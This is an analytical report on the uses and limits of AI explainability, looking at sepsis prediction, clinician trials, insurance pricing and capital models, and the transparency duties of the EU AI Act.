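Epic disputed the study. One of the researchers accepted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but said it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Later tests elsewhere mostly supported the researchers. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, published in 2026, puts the model's pooled AUC at 0.65, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites.

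Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The third row of the table gives the share of flagged patients who had sepsis when each version was set to catch 60% of cases.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
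|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Logistic regression | Gradient boosting |
| AUC across the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients with sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

Epic's new model works better than the old one but is harder to read. This doesn't prove that readability made the old model less accurate, because Epic also addressed earlier criticisms of its method and let each hospital tune the new version to its own past patients, as all four systems did. Still, outcome testing was enough to show the improvement.

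The second version still needs local checks. The alert threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or give its nurses far too many alerts. Even with a suitable threshold, staff would face 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The model also can't score patients reliably in their first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues left out 10% to 30% of sepsis patients, depending on the site. The model would not have helped those patients.

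By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Four years after the Michigan study, many buyers had not replaced a model that outsiders had found to be poor. Some may have judged that retraining staff and tuning a new model would cost too much. A better explanation is unlikely to persuade a hospital to switch to a newer model from the same vendor if published test results don't.

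Yet an explanation, even a plain list of inputs, might have exposed one of the first version's faults earlier. Wong and colleagues suggest that it performed poorly partly because it used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the doctor learns little from a warning based on that order.

### Clinicians and a biased model

The FDA's exemption for decision support assumes that a professional who can review the basis for a recommendation won't rely on it blindly. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested something close to this assumption. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states for an online experiment:

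1. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.
2. The first two cases came without AI, to measure each clinician's unaided accuracy.
3. In the next six, an AI gave its own predictions. For three of these cases the researchers used a standard model, and for the other three a systematically biased one.
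4. A random half of the clinicians also saw an image-based explanation that marked the parts of the X-ray behind the prediction.

The biased model's explanations were meant to reveal its bias. They highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Without AI help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows the change from that figure in percentage points.

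| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have offset only about two-thirds of the harm the biased model did to clinicians' performance.

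Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice when the model was using the wrong parts of the image and to stop relying on it. Unlike most of Chan's participants, these clinicians were shown the explanation without having to ask for it, so avoiding explanations can't account for the result. They may not have studied the explanation images, or may not have known what a sensible one looks like. The setting could also have mattered, since a mistake in an online survey harms nobody. The participants were also fairly young, with a median age of 34. A senior radiologist with a real patient might be more suspicious of the model.

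### Trials and reviews since then

Later findings are mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Of the 13 that measured whether explanations changed performance, five found an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings.

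*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 medical imaging studies and reports more favorable results for explanations. Trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it, and diagnostic decisions improved in 23 of 34. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions, and two found that they did.

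The good results for diagnosis are weaker evidence for explanations than they look, because some of the studies compared explained AI with no AI. In one of the stronger studies, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. Comparing only the first and last figures would credit the heatmap with the whole 6-point gain, although 5.2 points came from the prediction. When the heatmap led surgeons to change their minds, 31% of the changes were mistakes. In another study, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with heatmaps during actual shifts and did not change their diagnoses.

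Some explanations help clinicians. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions more accurately with explanations than with the AI's predictions alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which clinicians with explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The two studies with good safety results in Ud Din and colleagues' review used explanations designed to improve safety. One of them gave clinicians contrasting arguments rather than the heatmap that a standard software package generates.

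Language models can give written reasons or links to medical literature with their answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered questions alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians also judged whether each source supported the AI's answer, and what they did next varied greatly with that judgement.

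| Situation | No source seemed to support the AI | At least one source did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: physician switched | 34% (17 of 50) | 77% (93 of 121) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: physician held firm | 92% (23 of 25) | 35% (8 of 23) |

The physicians had good reason to give weight to the sources. When most of the physicians who rated a question saw support for the AI's answer, the answer was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% when they saw none. The assistant corrected 110 wrong answers and made 23 right ones wrong. But nobody saw the AI's answers without the sources, so the study can't separate the value of the sources from that of the answers. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may also have judged its sources more kindly. A citation gives the physician something to check rather than an account of how the model reached its answer, and that may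 be more useful.

Written explanations have helped doctors less. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study of skin diagnosis. Primary care physicians improved by 25.8% with a prediction alone and by 17.7% when a language model added an explanation, but the difference was not significant. Explanations did bring the physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, which may help them decide when to order another test. When the AI was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by 14.6% with the prediction alone and by 21.1% with an explanation added.

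Across these studies, explanations raise clinicians' trust more reliably than they help clinicians catch errors. This is good for vendors, which need staff to use their products, but has both benefits and drawbacks for hospitals. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) found that clinicians accepted advice more often when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came alone or with a chart of Shapley values. A vendor could reasonably conclude that it should invest in clear medical prose, which might help sell its product.

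### Validation or explanation

Before most of these trials, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that hospitals should not count on explanations to make AI safe. They point out that a heatmap shows which part of an image influenced a model's output, but not which feature of that part mattered. If the map highlights part of a lung, the model may have responded to fluid or to the texture of the image. Doctors tend to assume it was the feature they would have looked for themselves. The explanation may also be wrong, so the doctor has two uncertain outputs to judge instead of one.

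They recommend thorough validation on varied groups of patients, and compare AI to drugs that doctors prescribe because trials have shown they work, though nobody fully understands how. They accept that explanations can help developers and auditors study a model's general behaviour, but they object to using explanations to justify a decision about an individual patient. Jabbour and colleagues' results fit this argument well, since clinicians did not benefit even from explanations that pointed at the wrong part of the X-ray.

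The best reply is a case in which validation would have approved a dangerous model. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. One readable model learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved many of them. A hospital that used the model to choose whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that kept them alive.

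A test on past records would have scored the model higher for using this rule, because the records contained the same pattern. A randomised trial of the model in use could have exposed the problem, but it would have put patients at risk. Someone could also have checked the predictions for asthma patients separately, if they had thought to. A readable model let doctors spot a fault they hadn't suspected. The targeted explanations of Blattner and colleagues are less useful for finding such faults.

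The researchers gave up accuracy by choosing logistic regression. Their neural networks had predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset. But the networks might also have learned the asthma rule, along with others that nobody could see, so the team considered them too risky for real patients. This is voluntary willingness to pay in the sense defined at the start, although researchers made the choice, not a hospital with a budget. Caruana and colleagues later built a readable model that predicted about as well as the opaque ones they compared it with, and an expert could correct its asthma rule by hand.

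The two positions are more compatible than they seem. Ghassemi and colleagues doubt that an explanation helps a doctor with one patient, while experts found the asthma rule by examining a whole model before anyone used it. If both are right, explanations are more useful to the hospital's evaluation committee than to its emergency doctors. But a committee can inspect a proprietary model only as far as the vendor permits. To learn whether a sepsis model uses antibiotic orders, a hospital may have to make disclosure a condition of the sale.

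## How insurers justify their pricing and risk models

US car insurers often have to show regulators how they calculate premiums, so they need pricing models that an outsider can understand. In the EU, insurers that use their own models to decide how much capital to hold must show that managers rely on those models. Insurers also buy software that sellers advertise as transparent, including in some countries where no regulator approves their prices.

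### What a car insurer files

US states regulate insurance separately, and their laws generally forbid rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. A car insurer files its rates, the rules for applying them and the supporting evidence with each state's insurance department. In some states the department must approve the rates first, while in others the insurer can start charging them and the department may object later.

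Suppose the base premium for a year is $500. The insurer multiplies it by 1.2 for the driver's district, by 0.9 for five years without a claim and by 1.3 for being under 25:

$500 × 1.2 × 0.9 × 1.3 = $702

A regulator can challenge any of these factors. If the claims data support a factor of only 1.25 for young drivers, the premium should be $675. If the insurer has recorded the wrong district and the right one has a factor of 1.0, the driver should pay $585. A refused loan applicant can't do this kind of calculation from a list of reasons.

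The factors usually come from a generalised linear model (GLM). In a common version, the model adds up the effects of the inputs on the logarithm of the expected cost:

log(expected cost) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers, so a coefficient of 0.262 for young drivers becomes a factor of 1.3. The model estimates all the coefficients together, so if young drivers tend to live in expensive districts, their premiums don't count the same claims twice. It also produces p-values, which help a reviewer judge whether an apparent effect could be due to chance.

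A readable table can still rely on scores from an opaque model. A factor of 1.2 for "insurance score band C" looks as simple as one for a district, but the score may come from a vendor's model with dozens of inputs. Rough Notes' *Actuaries at Play* compares the GLM to the lettering on the outside of a black box. It quotes regulators as accepting in their guidance that the relationship between a complex model's output and cost "is not always easy to understand".

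### Rebuilding a complex model in a simpler form

Gradient boosting often predicts claims better than a GLM. *Improving Business Insurance Loss Models by Leveraging InsurTech Innovation* (2024) cites several studies that found this, the earliest of them a 2012 study of at-fault car accidents. *Boosting insights in insurance tariff plans with tree-based machine learning methods* (2019) tested models on a real insurer's portfolio, and boosted trees consistently beat GLMs, single trees and random forests on data held out from training.

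The 2019 paper suggested that insurers could use boosted trees to discover important inputs and interactions, then put these into a GLM. Later researchers developed this into a method for building a surrogate, a simple model that imitates a complex one:

1. The insurer trains boosted trees or a neural network on past claims.
2. Its actuaries vary each input and record how the average prediction changes.
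3. They group values with similar predictions, such as ages 30 to 45, into bands.
4. They look for pairs of inputs that have a different effect together than separately.
5. They fit a GLM to the bands and the chosen pairs, and file the GLM.

An invented example shows what the fourth step adds. An insurer has equal numbers of drivers in four groups, and its complex model predicts that young drivers of powerful cars will be unusually expensive to insure.

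| Driver and car | Actual claims cost | GLM without the pair | GLM with the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or over, ordinary car | $400 | $355 | $400 |
| Under 25, ordinary car | $600 | $645 | $600 |
| 25 or over, powerful car | $480 | $525 | $480 |
| Under 25, powerful car | $1,000 | $955 | $1,000 |

Without an interaction between driver age and car power, the GLM misprices every group by about $45. A competitor with better prices could take the two overcharged groups and leave the insurer with the two that pay too little. Adding one factor, 1.39 for young drivers of powerful cars, fixes this and keeps the model readable. But a complex model may contain hundreds of such interactions, and each one the insurer adds makes the filing longer. Leaving some out keeps the model easier to read but makes it less accurate.

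*Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data* (2023) tested surrogate GLMs for neural networks on Australian, Belgian and French data. The surrogates used more inputs than GLMs built directly and predicted the number of claims better on new data. For three French drivers chosen as low, medium and high risks, the surrogate predicted 0.020, 0.106 and 0.361 claims a year, so a readable model still put the high-risk driver's claims at 18 times the low-risk driver's. These results show the surrogate's gain over an ordinary GLM, not how much accuracy is lost by using it in place of the neural network.

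If an insurer uses the surrogate itself to set prices, the surrogate's tables show exactly how the insurer calculates each premium. This avoids the main problem with post hoc explanations, which is that they can misdescribe the model that sets the price. A regulator may still want to know why the insurer chose those bands, and the fact that a neural network found them is a weak justification.

### What reviewers ask for

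The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organisation of US state insurance regulators, wrote guidance on reviewing predictive models in its *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models White Paper*. The paper states that this guidance cannot change the legal standards for approving rates. An appendix sorts the information reviewers may request into four levels. According to the NAIC, reviewers typically request the most detailed level, which covers the model's basic building blocks, only if they have serious concerns about the rates.

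The appendix suits GLMs best, because some items, such as p-values, may not exist for other models. The NAIC's (2025) draft manual for its own model reviewers included a checklist of documents only for GLMs, with lists for other models to follow. An insurer that files a GLM therefore knows roughly what evidence to prepare, while one that files boosted trees may have to work this out with each state. That gives insurers a reason to file GLMs even where no rule forbids other models.

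The draft white paper caused a dispute over whether a rating factor needs a reason as well as statistical support. *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking*, from NAMIC, a trade body for mutual insurers, objected that regulators would have to demand proof that every factor was causal or intuitive, a requirement it said had no basis in law. Suppose drivers who pay annually make fewer claims than those who pay monthly. An insurer can argue that the law requires prices to match expected costs, so testing the factor against outcomes is enough. A reviewer can reply that a pattern nobody can explain may be a coincidence, or may stand in for something the insurer isn't allowed to use. Answering the reviewer requires some understanding of why the factor works, which outcome testing alone doesn't provide.

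Confidentiality was another objection. R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, had complained in *Some States Jumping the Gun on Predictive Modeling Review* that Maine was demanding previously undisclosed details of models that use credit-based scores. R Street warned in its comments on the white paper that states might breach confidentiality when collecting information.

Outsiders can't easily tell how often reviewers make insurers change a model. The NAIC's staff write technical reports for states that ask, but they don't recommend accepting or rejecting a model, write objections to the insurer, or test for disparate impact. Each state makes its own decision, and the NAIC's reports are confidential.

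Under the draft manual, NAIC staff were to reserve two more slots per model to review the insurer's replies to objections, and states were to call the insurer if important questions remained. The manual also predicted that insisting on complete submissions would save one NAIC report per filing. Reviewers evidently expect to question a first submission, and many submissions seem to arrive with gaps. This shows scrutiny, though an objection about a missing table counts the same as one about an unjustified factor.

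The shared database of reports may help reviewers more than any single document, because a state that receives a model can see what the NAIC or another state has already found in it. Specialists who ask follow-up questions and share their findings should spot far more hollow documents than the 5% assumed earlier, at least for GLMs, which they know well.

### The NAIC's questions about AI

Rate filing covers prices, but insurers also use AI to handle claims, detect fraud and decide whom to insure. In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin that states can issue as their own. States that adopt it expect insurers to have a written programme for governing AI. A lawyer on a panel said that 25 states had adopted it, according to meeting minutes from the NAIC (2026).

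To check how insurers follow the bulletin, regulators developed the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, since renamed the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Twelve states began testing it in March 2026. The NAIC (2026) introduced version 5.0 at the end of August, with four sets of questions that states may choose to use:

| Part | What the insurer provides |
|---|---|
| A | The number of AI systems and models it uses in each area of business |
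| B | Its programme for governing AI, as a narrative or a checklist |
| C | Details of its high-risk models |
| D | The data in its models, such as income, aerial images or voice analysis |

Version 5.0 added a question on how the company "ensures explainability and transparency into any AI models recommending or making decisions". The question appears only in the narrative option in Part B, and an insurer could answer it in a paragraph. In Part C, regulators ask how the insurer tests a high-risk model for accuracy, unfair discrimination and declining performance, when it last ran those tests, and whether it can modify the model. They do not ask how the model reaches its outputs. The insurer sets the criteria for which models count as high-risk.

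Version 5.0 does not exempt readable models. It describes GLMs as a machine learning technique that can also discriminate unfairly, and insurers must count them separately from generative AI and other models. Regulators can then decide not to ask further questions. An insurer might save some paperwork by using only GLMs, but it can't be sure of that in advance.

Hilton reports in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that insurers' trade groups heavily criticised the project before the trial began. During the trial, NAMIC reported that insurers wanted clearer definitions and a narrower scope. NAIC's *2026 Charges* (2026) scheduled the responsible working group to meet on November 16, 2026, during the national meeting where regulators planned to consider a final version.

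In August, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, told the same group that good evidence would include examples of a person challenging a model's result and changing it. Imsirovic considered a monitoring dashboard that never led to any action weak evidence. This standard is close to the third test of understanding. Imsirovic said that insurers' most consistent answer about governance is that a human is in the loop. Most of what they tell AM Best comes in conversation, and Imsirovic had not seen much documentation.

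States are also acting on their own. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026), published on December 4, reports that insurers there would also need ways to stop unauthorised actions by AI. California has sent insurers a survey, due on December 30, about how they use and oversee AI and what role vendors play (*California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*, Insurance Journal, 2026). The state's insurance department will use the answers to decide whether it needs new transparency standards. Another NAIC group is working on a framework for regulating vendors (*NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting*, Silverstein, 2026).

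### Outside data in Colorado and New York

Colorado and New York have gone further in regulating external consumer data, which comes from outside the usual insurance application and includes shopping habits and social media activity. A 2021 Colorado law, SB 21-169, forbids insurers to use such data, or algorithms based on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex and other protected traits. An insurer must tell the state which external data it uses and how, maintain a system for managing the risk of such discrimination, and have an officer attest that the system is in place. Colorado applied detailed rules to life insurers in 2023 and extended them to car and health insurers in 2025.

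In a July 2024 circular letter on pricing and underwriting (deciding whom to insure), New York's insurance regulator said it expects insurers to check whether their models disproportionately affect a protected group. If a model does, the insurer should look for a legitimate reason and then for a fairer alternative, much as lenders had reason to do before the CFPB changed Regulation B.

New York also expects insurers to give customers specific reasons for unfavourable decisions. An insurer can't excuse a vague reason by saying that its vendor's algorithm is secret. A life insurer that buys a risk score therefore needs a contract that lets it learn what drove the score. This may create demand for explanations from vendors that would otherwise supply only a number. The tests for discrimination create less demand for explanations because they only compare outcomes.

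### Models that decide how much capital to hold

EU insurers need a different kind of model to estimate how much they could lose in a bad year. Solvency II, the EU's financial rules for insurers since 2016, requires them to hold enough capital to survive a year so bad that it should happen only once in 200. An insurer can calculate this amount with a standard formula or ask its supervisor to approve an internal model built around its own risks.

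An internal model can save an insurer a lot of money by reducing the capital it must hold. Suppose the standard formula requires €500 million of capital and the insurer's own model requires €400 million. If capital costs the insurer 6% a year, the model saves €6 million annually, and the insurer would be willing to spend up to that much a year on building, checking and documenting it. Applying to use an internal model is usually voluntary, but the saving exists only because of the capital rules, so most of this spending still reflects derived demand.

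The supervisor asks for much more than a label. The directive sets six standards:

| Standard | What the insurer must show |
|---|---|
| Use test | It uses the model widely in running the business, especially in managing risk and capital |
| Statistical quality | The methods are sound, the assumptions realistic and the data accurate, complete and appropriate |
| Calibration | The resulting capital protects customers as well as the 1-in-200 standard would |
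| Profit and loss attribution | At least once a year, it traces profits and losses to their sources and compares these with the risks in the model |
| Validation | It regularly compares results with experience and tests how far they depend on key assumptions |
| Documentation | It records the theory, the assumptions and the circumstances in which the model doesn't work well |

The use test gives managers a reason to care whether the model is right. If they use it to decide how much reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to buy, the company loses money when the model is wrong. The detailed rules also require the people running the company to show an overall understanding of the model, which comes closer to requiring understanding than anything in US credit or medical device law. An insurer could still put the model's figures in board papers and make its decisions some other way.

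Outcome testing is a poor check on these models because the disasters they predict are so rare. If a model is right, there is a 95% chance of ten years without a 1-in-200-year loss. If the insurer would really run out of capital once every 50 years, the chance is still 82%, so a validator learns very little from ten years without such a loss.

The validator has to examine the assumptions instead. Suppose an insurer needs €100 million to cover storm losses and €100 million to cover falls in the stock market. A common formula combines them into €141 million if the two risks are unrelated, but €173 million if their correlation is 0.5. A few decades of data may not be enough to establish the correlation, so somebody has to think about why storm losses and market falls might happen together.

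The capital saving that pays for validation also discourages the insurer from finding some faults. In this example, a validator who persuaded the insurer to raise the correlation would cost it almost €2 million a year, while one who found that the model overstated a risk would save it money. Bank supervisors worried about the same bias when they asked for validators with no stake in the result. The UK kept most of these rules after leaving the EU, and its regulator has had insurers with internal models keep reporting the standard formula's result to help it detect "model drift", where successive changes to a model push the capital requirement down.

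Insurers keep validation reports private, so there is little public evidence of how many faults validators find. EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, has compared insurers' internal models by asking insurers to apply them to the same sample investments, and the results varied considerably. Some of the differences may reflect reasonable judgements about the future. But if each model passed its insurer's validation, validation alone did not reveal how much the models differed.

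In August 2025 EIOPA also published an opinion on AI governance, covering insurance uses that the EU's AI Act neither bans nor treats as high-risk. It explains how existing insurance law applies to AI and adds no new duties. EIOPA expects insurers to be able to explain an AI system's results in a way that suits the recipient, so a supervisor should get a fuller account than a customer. An insurer that can't fully explain a model can compensate with other safeguards, such as closer human oversight. An insurer that prefers an opaque model can therefore pay its own staff to supervise it instead of paying for a better explanation.

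### Selling transparent pricing models

Akur8, a Paris company founded in 2018, sells software that builds insurers' pricing models automatically and leaves actuaries in control of the result. It calls its method "transparent machine learning", and the output is a readable GLM. Of the products described so far, Akur8's is the one for which readability is most central to the sales pitch.

FF News' *Insurtech AI startup Akur8 closes $30M Series B* put Akur8's total funding at $42 million after the Series B. After a later round of $120 million, the total was $180 million, according to Insurtech Insights' *Akur8 Secures $120 Million in Series C Funding to Boost Growth*. The investors included Guidewire, which knows the market because it sells software to insurers.

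Akur8's customer numbers are its own claims. Its profile on the website of Celent, a research firm, lists more than 80 customers in over 40 countries, including AXA, Generali and Munich Re. In *Next-Gen Pricing and Reserving Platform*, Akur8 claims more than 300 insurers, but that figure includes users of its reserving software, which estimates what an insurer still owes on past claims, so they may not all use its pricing models. In March 2026, Akur8 (2026) announced that it had bought Slope Software, which makes modelling software for life insurers and pension firms. Akur8 advertises this software, too, as transparent and auditable.

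Public statements about why insurers buy the software come mostly from people who profit from selling it.

| Source of the statement | Reasons given |
|---|---|
| Akur8's profile on Celent | A tenfold cut in modelling time, 10% more predictive power, a possible 2–4% improvement in loss ratio, and the control that state regulators require |
| One Peak, an investor | Speed and accuracy, with full transparency, auditability and control |
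| Announcement about Mutual Capital Analytics, a customer | Efficient model building, explainable models and readable GLM outputs |
| Akur8's co-founder Brune de Linares | Insurers want tools that are both powerful and transparent |

The investor's statement comes from an Akur8 press release, the customer announcement from FF News' *Akur8's Core Platform Selected by Mutual Capital Analytics*, and the co-founder's remark from FinTech Global's *How Akur8 is building an end-to-end actuarial platform*. The first two put speed and accuracy first and present transparency as something the insurer doesn't have to sacrifice for them. The FinTech Global profile also ties control directly to regulators' demands. None of the four reasons is that reading a model helped an insurer find a fault.

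An insurer that believed the software would raise profits as claimed would have reason to buy it even if it had no interest in transparency. The loss ratio is the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims. If the claimed improvement in this ratio means two percentage points, it would be worth $2 million a year to an insurer with $100 million in premiums.

Akur8 also acquired Matrisk, whose software turns regulatory filings into searchable market intelligence, according to InsurTech Analyst's *Akur8 acquires Matrisk to launch Discover pricing intelligence*. An insurer that finds a competitor's factor of 1.3 for young drivers can set its own at 1.2. Insurers will thus pay voluntarily to search explanations that their competitors wrote for regulators, which gives those competitors a reason to reveal less in their filings.

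The best evidence that some insurers want readable models for their own use comes from Europe. Solvency II generally forbids EU countries to require advance approval of premiums, yet European insurers such as AXA and Generali are among Akur8's named customers. They could have used free gradient boosting software, which often predicts better than a GLM. If they use Akur8 for their European prices, they probably value being able to read and correct a model before it goes live, since a badly priced policy can lose money as soon as customers notice it.

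Insurers may have other reasons for choosing readable models. Some of their older computer systems may accept only tables of factors, and a group that also operates in the US may want the same kind of model everywhere. Discrimination and data protection laws also apply in Europe. Since GLM software is free, insurers are paying Akur8 to get a readable model faster and, if the company's claims are right, a more accurate one than their actuaries would build by hand.

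## What EU law requires and what firms produce in response

Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has let people demand an explanation of some decisions that computers make about them. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds several duties that people often group under "transparency". Most don't require anyone to explain how a model reaches its outputs, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the ones that come closest. The strongest pressure for explanations therefore still comes from the GDPR, as the EU's highest court has interpreted it in two cases about credit scores.

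### Five duties in the AI Act

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which supplies an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. If a bank scores applicants with a software company's model, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

| Duty | Who owes it to whom | What they must supply | Does it cover the model's reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Provider to regulators and outside assessors | Evidence that the system meets the Act's requirements | Its general logic, but not individual outputs |
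| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider to deployer | The system's purpose, accuracy, limits and oversight measures | Only "where applicable" |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | Deployer to the person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not necessarily |
| Disclosure of AI (Article 50) | Provider or deployer to the people who encounter it | Notice that a conversation or some content is artificial | No |
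| Model documentation (Article 53) | Provider of a general-purpose model to regulators, customers and the public | Facts about its training, testing, abilities and limits | No |

The Act requires technical documentation and instructions for use only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider must prepare the technical file before selling the system and keep it available to regulators for ten years. The file must cover the system's general logic and the reasons for the main design choices, much like the records US bank supervisors used to expect. The provider doesn't have to publish it. Small firms can use a simplified form, and the 2026 amendments extended this option to companies with fewer than 750 employees and turnover of up to €150 million, according to the Future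 of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

Article 13 comes closer to requiring an explanation. The provider must make a system transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". For a bank, interpreting a score of 640 could mean knowing that about 7% of borrowers with that score default, or knowing why a particular applicant received it. The instructions must always state how accurate the system is, but they must cover its ability to explain its output only "where applicable". A provider whose system can't explain its output could therefore argue that this clause doesn't apply. A regulator could reply that nobody can interpret such a system, so it fails the general requirement.

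Under Article 14, the provider must also enable the deployer's staff to oversee the system. Staff should be able to interpret its output correctly, override that output, stop the system and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. These aims can conflict. The medical trials suggest that adding a persuasive explanation to help staff interpret an output may also make them less likely to override it.

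Under *Article 86* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the person affected by a decision has the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank might reply that its system gave the applicant 480 points, that the minimum is 500, and that a loan officer confirmed the refusal. This describes the system's role but leaves out the missed payments that lowered the score. If a court decided that those payments were a main element of the decision, the bank would need to get that information from the system's provider.

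Article 86 of the AI Act applies even when a person makes the final decision. But it covers only systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, so it generally gives patients no right to an explanation when an AI medical device misreads their scan.

The other two duties have little to do with explaining decisions. Under Article 50, a company must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, and must mark synthetic images, sound, video and text so that software can detect them. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that these rules apply to systems in every risk category. Under Article 53, the developer of a large language model must document its training and testing, tell firms that build on the model what it can and can't do, and publish a summary of its training data. The developer can do all of this without knowing how the model reaches an answer.

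On its page *AI Act*, the European Commission, the EU's executive, justifies the law partly by saying that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision. The Act mostly addresses this problem indirectly, by requiring records of how providers built and tested their systems and requiring that people be able to overrule those systems.

### Which credit, insurance and medical systems count as high-risk

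A system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use, or because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I.

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Yes, except for detecting fraud | Annex III |
| Assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance | Yes | Annex III |
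| Setting prices in car or home insurance | No | Not on the list |
| Medical device that needs an outside assessment | Yes | Annex I |

Providers can avoid the Annex III category if their system poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares files for a person to assess. This exception doesn't cover profiling, which includes any automated assessment of someone's finances or reliability, so makers of credit scores can't use it. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's trade body, reminds its members in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) that systems for judging creditworthiness are high-risk.

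A lender might still avoid the category by using a simpler tool. The Act defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its outputs, so a scorecard whose points a committee chose by hand may fall outside the law altogether. The status of a scorecard that software fitted to past loans is less clear. If lenders adopted hand-built scorecards to escape the Act, that would be another case of derived demand.

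In the US, medical software can fall outside device regulation if it shows doctors the basis for its recommendations. EU device law has no such exemption, and software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs an outside assessment. Reed Smith, a law firm, confirms that medical devices remain in the high-risk category after the 2026 amendments, while AI in machinery has left it. But the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies warned in a press release, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), that a separate reform of device law could take medical devices out of the AI Act. Its members have an interest in the outcome because they sell these outside assessments.

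### What applies in December 2026

Providers of high-risk systems originally had to comply by 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and by 2 August 2027 for products. On 24 July 2026, the EU published the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed both deadlines.

| Duty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Documentation of general-purpose models | In force since August 2025; models released before then have until August 2027 |
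| Disclosure of AI | In force since August 2026 |
| Marking of synthetic content by older systems | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Technical documentation and instructions for use | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products |
| Right to an explanation | Officially in force since August 2026, but probably unusable so far |

The last row is uncertain because of how the EU drafted the delay. The European Parliament and Council postponed the sections of the Act that define high-risk systems and regulate their suppliers and users. The right to an explanation is in a different section, so it still starts on 2 August 2026. But the right covers only decisions that use high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

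The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use when those rules take effect, unless someone later significantly changes their design. Read literally, this exemption covers the whole Act, including the right to an explanation. On that reading, an applicant whom a bank refuses today would have no right under Article 86, and might still have none in 2029 if the bank was using the same model.

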